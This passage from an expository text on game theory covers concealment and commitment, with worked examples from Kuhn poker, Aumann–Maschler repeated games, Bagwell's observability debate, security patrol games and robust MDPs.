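Now let the adversary see the letter before guessing. Suppose the agent picks A with probability $x$ in state A and with probability $y$ in state B. Its letter then matches the state with probability $\tfrac12(1+x-y)$. An adversary who knows these odds guesses whichever state is likelier given the letter, and is right with probability $\tfrac12(1+|x-y|)$. The agent's expected payoff is

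$$\tfrac12(1+x-y)-(1+|x-y|)\;=\;-\tfrac12+\tfrac12(x-y)-|x-y| .$$

This is highest when $x=y$, so the agent should behave the same way in both states, and the value is $-\tfrac12$. The adversary can hold the agent to this value by guessing the agent's letter with probability $\tfrac34$ and the other letter otherwise. The agent then expects $1-2\cdot\tfrac34=-\tfrac12$ if it matches the state and $-2\cdot\tfrac14=-\tfrac12$ if it doesn't.

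An agent that had never learned the state would also get $-\tfrac12$. Knowing the state doesn't hurt the agent, consistent with the rule that information cannot hurt its owner in a zero-sum game, but it doesn't help either when the adversary sees the agent's move. If the adversary has to guess first, the value returns to 0, because the adversary guesses without having seen the agent's move and the agent gains nothing from seeing the guess.

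Concealment isn't always worthwhile. If the agent lost $L$ instead of 2 to a correct guess, the same calculation would show that it should match openly whenever $L$ is below 1 and ignore the state whenever $L$ is above 1. This game never requires a strategy between these two, but poker usually does.

### Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn solved a three-card version of poker in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, three years before his theorem on behavioural strategies. The cards are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Each player puts in an ante of 1 and takes one card. The agent acts first and either passes or bets 1 more. If it bets, the adversary can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose its ante. If the agent passes, the adversary can also pass, or bet, in which case the agent has to call or fold. Unless someone folds, the higher card wins.

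Nobody should call with a 1 or fold a 3. Opening with a bet on a 2 is pointless, because a 1 will fold and a 3 will call. For the same reason, the adversary should not bet a 2 after a pass, but should always bet a 3. The remaining choices require randomisation, and Kuhn found every optimal way to make them. The agent has an optimal strategy for each number $g$ between 0 and 1, while the adversary has only one.

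| Decision | Optimal probability |
|---|---|
| Agent opens with a bet, holding 3 | $g$ |
| Agent opens with a bet, holding 1 | $g/3$ |
| Agent passes with a 2, then calls a bet | $(1+g)/3$ |
| Adversary bets after a pass, holding 1 | $1/3$ |
| Adversary calls a bet, holding 2 | $1/3$ |

The solution is much simpler in this form than as a mixture of complete plans. The agent has 27 plans and the adversary 64, and the agent's optimal mixtures form a five-dimensional set. Describing the agent's behaviour card by card reduces this set to the single number $g$.

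Betting with a 1 is a bluff, and how often the agent bluffs determines how much a bet reveals. Suppose the adversary holds the 2 and the agent bets. The agent must have the 3 or the 1, which were equally likely before the bet. Because the agent bets the 1 a third as often as the 3, the odds are now three to one that it has the 3. If the adversary calls, it loses 2 three times in four and wins 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1. Folding also loses 1, so the adversary can't profit from what the bet revealed.

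An agent that always bet its 3s and never bluffed would reveal its card with every bet, so the adversary could safely fold every 2. Even if it played its other cards optimally, this agent would lose $\tfrac19$ a hand, twice the minimum it could achieve.

What it needs to lose is $\tfrac1{18}$, and the figure comes from playing each card against the adversary's strategy in the table.

- **Holding 1,** the agent loses its ante if it passes. If it bluffs, a 3 calls and costs it 2, while a 2 folds two times in three and calls otherwise, which averages out to 0. Either way the agent expects $-1$.
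- **Holding 2,** it passes. A 3 then bets, and folding costs 1. A 1 passes two times in three, which wins the agent 1, and otherwise bluffs the agent out of its ante, for an average of $\tfrac13$. The two cases together average $-\tfrac13$, and the agent would do no better by calling.
- **Holding 3,** it wins 1 from a 1, which folds to a bet, and an average of $\tfrac43$ from a 2, which sometimes calls. It expects $\tfrac76$, and it would expect the same if it passed and waited for a bet.

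The average over the three cards is

$$\tfrac13\left(-1-\tfrac13+\tfrac76\right)=-\tfrac1{18}.$$

The first player can play optimally with $g=0$, which means opening with a pass whatever the card. This reveals nothing about the card, yet the player still loses $\tfrac1{18}$. Kuhn thought it plausible to blame the loss on the first player's being "forced to take the initiative", but that can't mean that the opening move gives the card away.

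Minipoker, a close relative of Kuhn's game, gives a better explanation. Dreef and Borm (2003) analyse it in *On the Role of Chance Moves and Information in Two-Person Games*. It has the same three ranks, antes and bet, but a pass by the first player leads straight to a comparison of cards. Only the first player can bet, and that player wins $\tfrac1{18}$ a hand. When the agent in Kuhn's game always passes, the rest of the hand is minipoker with the adversary as the first player. Both results therefore measure the advantage of choosing whether to bet on a hidden card against someone who can only call or fold.

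The bettor's advantage depends entirely on its card being hidden. When Dreef and Borm let the second player see that card, the value of minipoker falls to 0, because the second player then calls only when it will win. When the bettor sees the second player's card instead, the bettor's advantage doubles to $\tfrac19$.

In Kuhn's game the agent may bet too, and whether that helps depends on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for other ratios of bet to ante. With an ante of 1 and a bet of $b$, the agent loses

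$$\frac{b^2}{6(2+b)}\ \text{ for } b\le 1,\qquad \frac{b(2-b)}{6(2+b)}\ \text{ for } 1\le b\le 2 .$$

The second formula also gives the loss for an agent that always passes when bets are smaller. If the bet is half the ante, that agent loses $\tfrac1{20}$ a hand, while an agent that opens with its 3s and bluffs at the right rate loses $\tfrac1{60}$. Once the bet is as large as the ante, opening with a bet gains the agent nothing.

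The loss is greatest when the bet equals the ante, and it disappears when the bet is twice the ante. At that size, bluffing risks too much for either player. The adversary can do no better than to bet only its 3s, the agent folds its 2s to a bet, and neither needs to randomise. The adversary's bets then reveal its card and win it nothing extra.

### The dealer's seat in Texas hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a poker game that people play outside research. It has two players and fixed bet sizes, and each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues, in *Heads-up Limit Hold’em Poker is Solved*, computed a strategy so close to optimal that a perfect opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand from it. (The big blind is the larger of the two bets players must make before seeing their cards.) They chose that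 threshold because someone playing 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for seventy years could not reliably tell such a strategy from an exact solution.

The computation also set limits on the value of the dealer's seat. The strategy's worst result as dealer gives the lower limit, and its worst result in the other seat gives the upper one. The dealer wins between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds a hand, or about 89 cents if the big blind is \$10. These limits proved that the dealer has the advantage, as players had long believed.

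The dealer acts first in the opening round of betting, before any public cards appear, and last in the other three rounds. So for most of the hand, the dealer sees what the opponent does before deciding, and as the hand goes on, the bets get larger and there is more to infer from them. The dealer also posts the smaller of the two forced bets, which accounts for some of the difference between the seats. The 89 cents therefore measures the combined effect of the betting order and the forced bets, not the value of acting last alone.

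As dealer, the strategy almost never makes the final raise allowed in the first round. Even with a pair of aces, the best starting hand, it does so less than 0.01% of the time. This looks like what Kuhn called "underbidding" in his small game, where a player passes with a 3. If a player made that raise only with its best hands, the opponent would know when to fold.

### When the same secret matters again and again

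A player's cards in poker matter for only one hand. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler asked how a player should use a secret that stays valuable over many rounds. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) sets out their model. Chance picks a state once, according to probabilities that both sides know, and only the agent learns it. The two sides then play the same game repeatedly, choosing simultaneously in each round and seeing each other's choice afterwards. The adversary does not see the payoffs during play, much as traders may deal for months in an asset whose worth becomes known only at the end. The agent wants the highest long-run average payoff.

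Neither side moves first within a round, but the opponent sees each of the agent's actions before playing the later rounds.

In one example, the state is A or B with equal probability, and only the agent knows it. Each player picks a letter, and the agent earns 1 if both letters match the state and 0 otherwise. In a single round, the agent should pick the true state. The adversary wants to pick the other letter and succeeds half the time, so the value is $\tfrac12$.

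If the agent does the same in a long game, the adversary knows the state from the second round on and always picks the wrong letter. The agent earns $\tfrac12$ on average in the first round and nothing after that. If the agent instead ignores the state and tosses a fair coin every round, its letter is right half the time. The adversary's letter is also right half the time on average, whatever the adversary does, so the agent earns an average of $\tfrac14$ a round. Aumann and Maschler proved that the agent can't do better in the long run.

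Their general method starts from the non-revealing game, in which neither side knows the state. Let $p$ be the probability of state A and $u(p)$ the value of one round of this game. In the example, an agent that picks A with probability $1-p$ gets $p(1-p)$ against either letter, which is the most it can guarantee, so $u(p)=p(1-p)$. An informed agent can always guarantee $u(p)$ by playing as if it didn't know the state.

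Sometimes the agent should reveal part of what it knows to the adversary. In another example from Renault's survey, the agent chooses a row, the adversary chooses a column, and the agent receives the payoffs below.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, Top | $4$ | $0$ | $2$ |
| State A, Bottom | $4$ | $0$ | $-2$ |
| State B, Top | $0$ | $4$ | $-2$ |
| State B, Bottom | $0$ | $4$ | $2$ |

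If the adversary learns the state, it plays Middle in A and Left in B, and the agent gets 0. If the agent reveals nothing and the states are equally likely, the adversary plays Right, where the gains and losses cancel, and the agent again gets 0. But the agent can secure 1 by choosing Top with probability $\tfrac34$ in state A and $\tfrac14$ in state B, then repeating the chosen row forever. When the adversary sees Top, it puts the probability of A at $\tfrac34$. Left now gives the agent an average of 3, and Middle and Right give 1 each. The gains and losses under Right no longer cancel because A is more likely than B, and Middle still gives the agent a positive average because the state may be B.

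Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers all such cases. By choosing how its early actions depend on the state, the agent can split the adversary's initial belief $p$ into any collection of later beliefs $p_s$, reached with probabilities $\lambda_s$, provided they average out to $p$. After that it gives nothing further away and earns $u(p_s)$. The long-run value of the game is the best the agent can do in this way:

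$$\operatorname{cav} u(p)\;=\;\max\Big\{\sum_s \lambda_s\,u(p_s)\;:\;\sum_s\lambda_s p_s=p\Big\}.$$

The notation $\operatorname{cav}u$, short for "concavification", means the lowest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. On a graph, the agent can replace any dip in $u$ with a straight line across it. The function $p(1-p)$ has no dips, so the agent keeps its secret in the letter game. In the game with three columns, $u$ is 1 at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$ and drops to 0 between them, so the line across the dip gives the agent a value of 1.

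To see why the agent can't beat this figure, consider what the adversary believes after each round, given the agent's strategy. On average, its next belief equals its current one. Since a belief has to stay between 0 and 1, the squares of its steps add up to no more than $p(1-p)$ on average, however long the game lasts. It follows that over $T$ rounds the average step is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{T}} .$$

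At even odds and 10,000 rounds, that is half a percentage point. When a belief barely moves, the agent must be acting almost the same way in both states, so it earns barely more than $u$ at that belief. An adversary that plays each round as the non-revealing game for its current belief therefore holds the agent's average payoff to the average of $u$ over those beliefs, plus an amount that shrinks towards 0. Since the beliefs average $p$, the average of $u$ over them is at most $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$.

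In that argument, the adversary knows the agent's strategy, which it needs to calculate its beliefs. Renault explains why the adversary does no worse if it has to announce its own strategy first. A game of $T$ rounds is finite, so by von Neumann's theorem the adversary has an optimal strategy for it that works against everything the agent might do. The adversary can play this strategy for $T$ rounds, forget what it has seen, and start again. If $T$ is large enough, this holds the agent as close to $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ as the adversary likes.

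This way out depends on the payoff being an average. Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025), in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side*, consider other long-run objectives, assuming only that changing finitely many moves never changes the payoff. For example, an investor may care how much profits fluctuate, and a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough. An agent that announces its strategy first can still secure exactly $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, and it needs to disclose information only once, at the start. But the adversary may no longer have a single strategy that holds the agent to this figure whatever the agent does. Castellon Koltun and colleagues construct a game in which the maxmin and minmax values differ even though the players take turns, so simultaneous moves do not cause the difference.

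*A 2-Person Game with Lack of Information on 1½ Sides* (Sorin and Zamir, 1985) shows that the value can also fail to exist with ordinary average payoffs if the agent knows the state but is unsure what the adversary believes about it. The agent then can't plan how far to shift the adversary's belief, because it doesn't know where that belief starts.

According to *Repeated Games with Lack of Information and SR players*, a patient agent whose actions are visible gets the same payoff against a succession of short-lived opponents as against one equally patient opponent. This applies, for example, to a firm that knows how good its products are and sells to customers who think only about today's purchase but can see the firm's record with earlier customers.

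The agent has less reason to hide the state when the state changes often. If chance drew a fresh state before every round of the letter game, the agent could use its knowledge freely and earn $\tfrac12$ each round, because its past letters would reveal nothing about the current state. *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information* (2014) studies the cases in between, where the state persists from one round to the next with some probability between $\tfrac12$ and 1, and where the right amount to disclose is hard to work out even in a game this small. Hörner, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille had found a strategy that is optimal for the agent when this probability is at most $\tfrac23$. The later paper proves that the strategy remains optimal up to about 0.719 and shows that it is no longer optimal at about 0.733.

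### Is the best plan still best halfway through?

So far each player has chosen a complete plan at the start, judged it by what it guarantees over the whole game, and stuck to it. In 1972 Aumann and Maschler questioned this in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, offering examples that they believed "cast doubt on" the usual view that players with perfect recall do well to follow their optimal behavioural strategies.

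According to Ponssard's *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (1974), the problem in their main example is that an optimal strategy may guarantee a player less from some point in the game onwards than another strategy would. Ponssard restates the argument with his own small poker game. The agent gets a high or a low card with equal probability. It can drop out, for a payoff of 0, or make a small or a large raise. The adversary sees the raise but not the card, and drops or calls. The agent's payoffs after a raise are as follows:

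| | Adversary drops | Adversary calls |
|---|---|---|
| High card, small raise | $1$ | $2$ |
| High card, large raise | $1$ | $3$ |
| Low card, small raise | $1$ | $-1$ |
| Low card, large raise | $1$ | $-2$ |

The agent's optimal strategy is to always make the large raise with a high card and to make it with probability $\tfrac23$ with a low card. The adversary should respond to a large raise by dropping with probability $\tfrac23$ and calling with probability $\tfrac13$. The agent's expected payoff is then $\tfrac53$ with a high card and 0 with a low one, so the value of the game is $\tfrac56$.

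After a large raise, the adversary loses 1 for certain by dropping. Following the optimal plan also loses 1 on average against an agent that bluffs at the right rate, since the card is then high three times in five and calling loses 1 on average. But if the agent makes the large raise only with a high card, the plan loses $\tfrac23\cdot1+\tfrac13\cdot3=\tfrac53$ on average. Dropping therefore appears to be just as good against an agent that bluffs at the right rate and much better in the worst case, so it is unclear why an adversary who cares about guarantees would follow the plan.

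One answer is that the bad case isn't as bad as it looks from there. An agent that never bluffs wins $\tfrac53$ when its card is high and nothing when it is low. This averages $\tfrac56$ over the whole game, which is all the plan guaranteed from the start. If the adversary always drops, the agent can do better than $\tfrac56$ by raising with every card and winning 1 each time.

Recalculating the worst case also caused the problem in Walley's coin bet, but there the agent was guarding against an opponent who could still choose. Here the agent has already raised, so nothing the adversary does now can change how often the agent bluffs. Dropping would be safe if the adversary could change its mind only this once and the agent hadn't foreseen it. But the adversary can't make dropping its rule, because an agent that expects this will bluff every time. Whether the optimal plan is still right after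 the raise therefore depends on whether the adversary is choosing a single action or a policy that others can predict. The minimax theorem is about policies, and it doesn't determine what a player should do if it can depart from one unnoticed.

Ponssard explains this using the saddle point, where the adversary's optimal strategy has two properties. It is a best reply to the agent's optimal strategy, and it limits what the agent can win with any other strategy. After a large raise, only the first property still holds. He expected both to hold at every decision only in games where the players see everything.

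*Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (Davis, 1974) took up Aumann and Maschler's questions in *Management Science*, which had published their 1972 paper. *A Discussion of Minimax*, a letter in the same issue, clarified its author's position on the principle. Hart et al. (1994) group the 1972 paper with an earlier criticism by Daniel Ellsberg, and point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for individual choice under risk do not imply that a player should judge a zero-sum game by its value. They propose a single analysis from which both the players' utilities and the value follow.

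In Ponssard's game, an agent playing optimally never makes the small raise. The adversary's optimal strategies all call it with a probability between $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$, which is what it takes to deter the raise. If the agent makes the raise anyway, the deterrent has failed, and dropping would again guarantee the adversary a loss of no more than 1. To decide whether to call, the adversary would need to know how likely the card is to be high. It knows only that the agent has made a mistake, and because the agent's optimal strategy never makes this raise, that strategy gives no probability for the card after one.

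The same difficulty limits what it means to have solved hold'em. For a game like checkers, a solution can give the best play from every legal position, including those that only blunders could produce. Bowling and colleagues explain that this stronger standard is not well defined for poker, because a position in the middle of a hand has no unique value. Its value depends on which hands each player would have played to that point.

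## First-mover advantage in the 1990s: commitment that is imperfectly observed

In a zero-sum game, letting the opponent see a move can only hurt the player who makes it. Economics students usually learn the opposite, that a firm can gain by moving first and letting its rival see the move. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) traces this lesson to Heinrich von Stackelberg, who argued in 1934 that a firm competing with one rival benefits if it can commit to a production quantity. In 1960 Thomas Schelling pointed out that this works only if the commitment is irreversible and the rival reliably learns of it. The debate of the 1990s was about the second condition.

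### Why a leader can gain

The economist Kyle Bagwell used a small example with two competing firms, a leader and a follower. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives the payoffs, with the leader's first in each cell.

| | Follower: small output | Follower: moderate output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large output | $5,\,2$ | $3,\,1$ |
| Leader: moderate output | $6,\,3$ | $4,\,4$ |

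If the firms choose at the same time, moderate output is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also moderate output, and each firm gets 4.

Now suppose the leader chooses first and the follower sees its choice. If the leader chooses large output, the follower does best with small output, which earns it 2 instead of 1, and the leader gets 5. If the leader chooses moderate output, it gets 4 as before. The leader therefore commits to large output and gains 1, while the follower loses 2.

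The leader gains because the two firms' interests partly coincide. Once the leader has chosen a large output, both firms prefer the follower to choose a small one. That can't happen in a zero-sum game, where the follower's best reply is always the worst one for the leader.

### Bagwell's result and the reply

Suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's output, and the report is correct with probability $q$. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the first-mover advantage.

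The leader wants to choose large output and have the follower trust the report. But a follower who is sure that the leader chose large output knows that any report of moderate output is a mistake. Acting on that report would lower its payoff by 1, so it ignores the report and always chooses small output. The leader can then switch to moderate output and earn 6. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, the leader chooses moderate output and the follower does the same whatever the report, as in the simultaneous game.

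When the report is perfect, the follower earns 2 against a leader that chooses large output whether it trusts the report or always chooses small output, because no false report arrives. Even slight noise breaks this tie. According to *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998), the noisy game has the same pure-strategy equilibria as the simultaneous one whenever the follower has a single best reply to each of the leader's actions.

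*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997), a reply to Bagwell, showed that his conclusion depends on leaving out randomisation. If the players can randomise, the game also has an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome.

In this equilibrium, the leader chooses large output with probability $q$ and moderate output with probability $1-q$. A report of moderate output is then as likely to be false as true, since both cases have probability $q(1-q)$. The follower is indifferent between its two replies to such a report, so it is willing to randomise. It chooses small output with probability $(4q-3)/(4q-2)$, which makes the leader indifferent too. After a report of large output, it always chooses small output. The leader's expected payoff is

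$$5-\frac{1-q}{2q-1},$$

which is 4.875 when the report is right nine times in ten and approaches 5 as the noise disappears. The equilibrium exists only if $q$ is at least $\tfrac34$.

Turocy computed every equilibrium when the report is 99 per cent accurate and found three. The leader gets 4 in Bagwell's equilibrium, about 4.99 in the one just described, which is close to its preferred outcome, and about 4.01 in a third, in which it rarely chooses large output. The value of committing therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

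Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the outcome close to 5. In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) found less support for this outcome when they studied populations of players who gradually move towards strategies that earn more. Under most of the learning processes they considered, these populations could settle on Bagwell's equilibrium, even with very little noise. In one class of processes, where players occasionally experiment at random, this was the only long-run outcome once the population exceeded one divided by the error rate, or 100 players for an error rate of 1 per cent. Only one process always led to the leader's preferred outcome, and Oechssler and Schlag considered its assumptions about what players know somewhat unrealistic.

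Huck and Müller tested the question on students, using a game with very similar payoffs. They ran it with reports that were 100, 99 and 90 per cent accurate. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. With 99 per cent accuracy, 13 leaders chose large output in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With 90 per cent accuracy, the number rose from 7 to 14. With 100 per cent accuracy, it fell from 15 to 14, and Huck and Müller suspected that some leaders had become bored and were trying something different.

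The leaders' choices favour van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but the followers' choices fit it less well. In that equilibrium, followers who receive a report of moderate output choose small output 49 per cent of the time in the 99 per cent version and 38 per cent in the 90 per cent version. Over the two versions, followers in the experiment did so in only 11 of 66 cases. Most believed the report, which is not how followers behave in any of the three equilibria. If the follower trusts the report, large output is the leader's better choice as long as the report is right more than three-quarters of the time.

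Later work found that the value of commitment depends heavily on the details of the setting. Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph that commitment regains its value if players sometimes choose the wrong action by accident. When these mistakes are more common than false reports, a surprising report is probably true, and the follower should act on it. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) showed that, barring coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation survives small noise, even with many leaders and followers. *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) described a setting where even randomisation doesn't help, because the leader must first buy an input from a supplier who sets the price.

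The follower may also have to pay to observe the leader. A follower who is already certain what the leader did has no reason to pay, and the leader can exploit that. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2007) shows that even small costs eliminate the value of commitment in contests, where the follower can pay to see the leader's effort, but that the value survives in tournaments, where the follower can pay to see how effective that effort was. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and the contest has a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

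### Why slight noise matters little in a zero-sum game

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the agent the same payoff, and that payoff changes smoothly with the noise.

Suppose the agent acts once and the adversary then replies to a signal that is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. Any rule the adversary uses to turn signals into replies produces the same reply as it would under perfect observation, except when the signal is wrong. If $M$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, the noise changes the expected payoff from any pair of strategies by at most $\varepsilon M$. What each of the agent's strategies guarantees therefore changes by no more than that, and neither does the best guarantee. Writing $v_\varepsilon$ for the value with noise and $v_0$ for the value without it,

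$$|v_\varepsilon-v_0|\;\le\;\varepsilon M .$$

In matching pennies, $M=2$ and $\varepsilon=1-q$, so noise can raise the agent's payoff by at most $2(1-q)$ above the $-1$ it gets when its move is perfectly observed. The value $1-2q$ meets this bound exactly. With a signal that is 99 per cent accurate, the agent gets $-0.98$.

The payoffs in Bagwell's game change just as gradually with the noise, but a tiny change in payoffs can break a tie and so destroy an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, breaking a tie may change which strategies are optimal but has little effect on the value. Noise also has the opposite effect on the first mover in a zero-sum game, protecting it from an opponent who observes its move.

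### Committing to odds

Bagwell's leader can do better still by committing to odds instead of a single output. Suppose it announces that it will choose large output with probability $p$, and the follower hears this but doesn't see the draw. The follower expects $2p+3(1-p)=3-p$ from small output and $p+4(1-p)=4-3p$ from moderate output, so small output is at least as good for it when $p\ge\tfrac12$. If the follower chooses small output, the leader gets $5p+6(1-p)=6-p$. This falls as $p$ rises, so the leader should announce even odds, for a payoff of 5.5. The follower is indifferent at exactly even odds, but the leader can make it strictly prefer small output by raising $p$ slightly.

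*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) shows that the same comparison holds more generally. When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, its equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. They are also at least as high as in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and neither gains by disobeying.

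If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader can do at least as well by announcing the odds of its actions as it does in any correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, the follower can use its recommendation to work out the odds of each of the leader's actions, and the recommended reply is a best reply to those odds. If the leader announces these odds itself, the follower gives the same reply or one the leader likes better. By announcing the odds that go with the recommendation it likes best, the leader gets at least the average over all recommendations, which is its payoff in the correlated equilibrium.

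An earlier report, *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004), shows that if the follower can break ties either way, the leader's equilibrium payoffs form an interval. In games without coincidental ties, this interval is a single number.

In a zero-sum game, the leader gains nothing by committing to odds, because by the minimax theorem the agent gets the value of the game whichever side announces its odds first.

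### Patrols that an attacker may or may not watch

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR to plan road checkpoints and dog patrols. In its model, the police move first by committing to the odds of each possible schedule, and an attacker learns those odds through surveillance before choosing a target. But an attacker may strike without watching first, in which case the two sides are in effect choosing simultaneously, and the police may not know whether the attacker has watched.

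This wouldn't matter in a zero-sum game, because the same strategies are optimal in both cases. Security games usually aren't zero-sum, since an attacker may care about publicity or the cost of an attack in ways that don't concern the defender. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) asked when the defender can use the same strategy in both cases. They assumed that when the attacker strikes a target, the defender does better and the attacker does worse if that target is covered.

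When the attacker can hit only one target, the defender's equilibrium strategies in the simultaneous game are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. The defender plays as it would in a zero-sum game against the attacker, even though its own payoffs are different.

The best strategies to announce are also of this kind if a patrol that can cover a group of targets can cover any part of that group instead. Suppose the announced odds left the attacker with more than the minimum. The defender could then cover all the attacker's favourite targets a little more while keeping them equally attractive, and do better at each of them, so the announcement can't have been the best one. Airport patrols that cover one target at a time satisfy the condition.

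Air marshals don't satisfy it as easily, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which one patrol covers either targets 1 and 2 together or two other targets that the attacker never wants to hit. The payoffs for targets 1 and 2 are as follows.

| | Defender, if covered | Defender, if uncovered | Attacker, if covered | Attacker, if uncovered |
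|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | $10$ | $9$ | $2$ | $5$ |
| Target 2 | $-2$ | $-3$ | $3$ | $4$ |

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. If it announces that it will cover the pair with probability $c$, the attacker expects a payoff of $5-3c$ from target 1 and $4-c$ from target 2. The two payoffs are equal at $c=\tfrac12$, and the attacker prefers target 1 when $c$ is lower. So the defender announces $c=\tfrac12$, sends the patrol to the unattractive targets the rest of the time, and expects a payoff of 9.5.

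If the attacker can't see the odds, holding the patrol back no longer influences the attacker's choice, and the defender does best to cover targets 1 and 2 all the time. The attacker expects this and hits target 2, leaving the defender with $-2$. The defender gains 11.5 from being watched, because it can then steer the attacker towards a target they both prefer.

Deterrence can also make the two strategies differ when the attacker hits several targets at once. In another of their examples, the defender loses 11 if a sensitive target is hit without a guard and 10 if it is hit with one. The defender also loses 3 for each of two ordinary targets hit without a guard, and nothing for one hit with a guard. The defender has one guard, and the attacker hits two targets. If the attacker can see the odds of each target being guarded, the defender guards the sensitive target two-thirds of the time,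 just often enough that the attacker chooses the ordinary targets, and its expected loss is 5. If the attacker can't see the odds, guarding the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack on it and reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender leaves it unguarded and loses 12.5 on average.

To find out how common such cases are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each combination of settings. With one attack and patrols that had to cover two or three targets together, fewer than 6 per cent of games had a best strategy to announce that was not an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. These exceptions disappeared as the number of available patrol routes grew, but they were common with two or three simultaneous attacks.

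Korzhyk and colleagues also modelled uncertainty about surveillance by letting chance decide whether the attacker sees the defender's mixed strategy. If a strategy is best to announce and also belongs to an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, it remains an equilibrium strategy whatever the probability of surveillance. Every optimal strategy in a zero-sum game meets both conditions, so the defender doesn't need to estimate that probability.

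The attacker in these models sees either all of the defender's odds or none of them. In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) considers cases in between, where an attacker can observe some aspects of the defender's actions but not others.

### Games that the first player wins

Some zero-sum games favour the first player even though the opponent sees every move. In nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can force a win from heaps of 3, 4 and 5, but the second player can force one from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7.

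Each heap size is a sum of different powers of two, so 3 is 2+1, 5 is 4+1 and 7 is 4+2+1. A position is balanced if each power appears an even number of times across the heaps. Any move from a balanced position unbalances it, because it changes only one heap. From an unbalanced position, a player can always restore the balance. The empty table is balanced, so a player who always leaves a balanced position eventually takes the last counter. Heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7 are balanced, so the first player loses against perfect play. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the first player can restore the balance by taking two counters from the heap of 3.

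In Hex, two players place stones on a board, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides, and the game can't end in a draw. *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) credits John Nash with the proof that the first player can force a win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere, then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone is never a disadvantage in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The advantage comes from having an extra stone on the board. The proof doesn't show how to win, and finding a winning strategy on a large board is very hard.

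James Allen and Victor Allis independently proved in 1988 that the first player can also force a win in Connect Four. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table that records whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss. The calculation took 47 hours on one processor core, and the table fills 89.6 gigabytes. The first player can start in the centre and force a win by the 41st disc of a possible 42. Moving first isn't always enough to win, since perfect play in checkers leads to a draw.

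These results are not evidence that being seen to commit to a move helps. The rules put the two players in different positions, and one may be better than the other. Hiding the first player's discs in Connect Four would only take information away from the second player, so the first player could still force a win. The first player doesn't need to keep its strategy secret either. Böck has put the complete table online, and a first player who follows it will win even if the opponent has a copy.

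## Robust decision processes from 2005: what nature sees before it chooses the probabilities

In the games so far, both players knew the odds of every chance move, but planners usually have to estimate from past data how often each action leads to each state. Iyengar (2002) warned in *Robust dynamic programming* that a plan which ignores the errors in these estimates can perform badly. A robust MDP guards against the errors by letting an adversary, called nature, choose the transition probabilities from an uncertainty set, such as all those close enough to the estimates. The agent still sees the state at every step.

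Call a complete list of transition probabilities a model. Let $\mathcal P$ be the uncertainty set, $P$ a model in it, and $\pi$ the agent's policy, which is the usual word for a strategy in an MDP. If $R(\pi,P)$ is the agent's expected total reward, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P).$$

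This is a maxmin value, so the agent in effect announces its policy and nature responds with the worst model. If the data give a 95 per cent chance that $\mathcal P$ contains the true model, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the policy's guarantee holds in the real world.

Satia and Lave proposed models of this kind in 1973. The modern theory dates from the journal version of Iyengar's report (Iyengar 2005), which identified a condition on the uncertainty set that makes the problem tractable. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), work out how the answer depends on what nature sees before it chooses the probabilities.

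### Rectangular uncertainty sets

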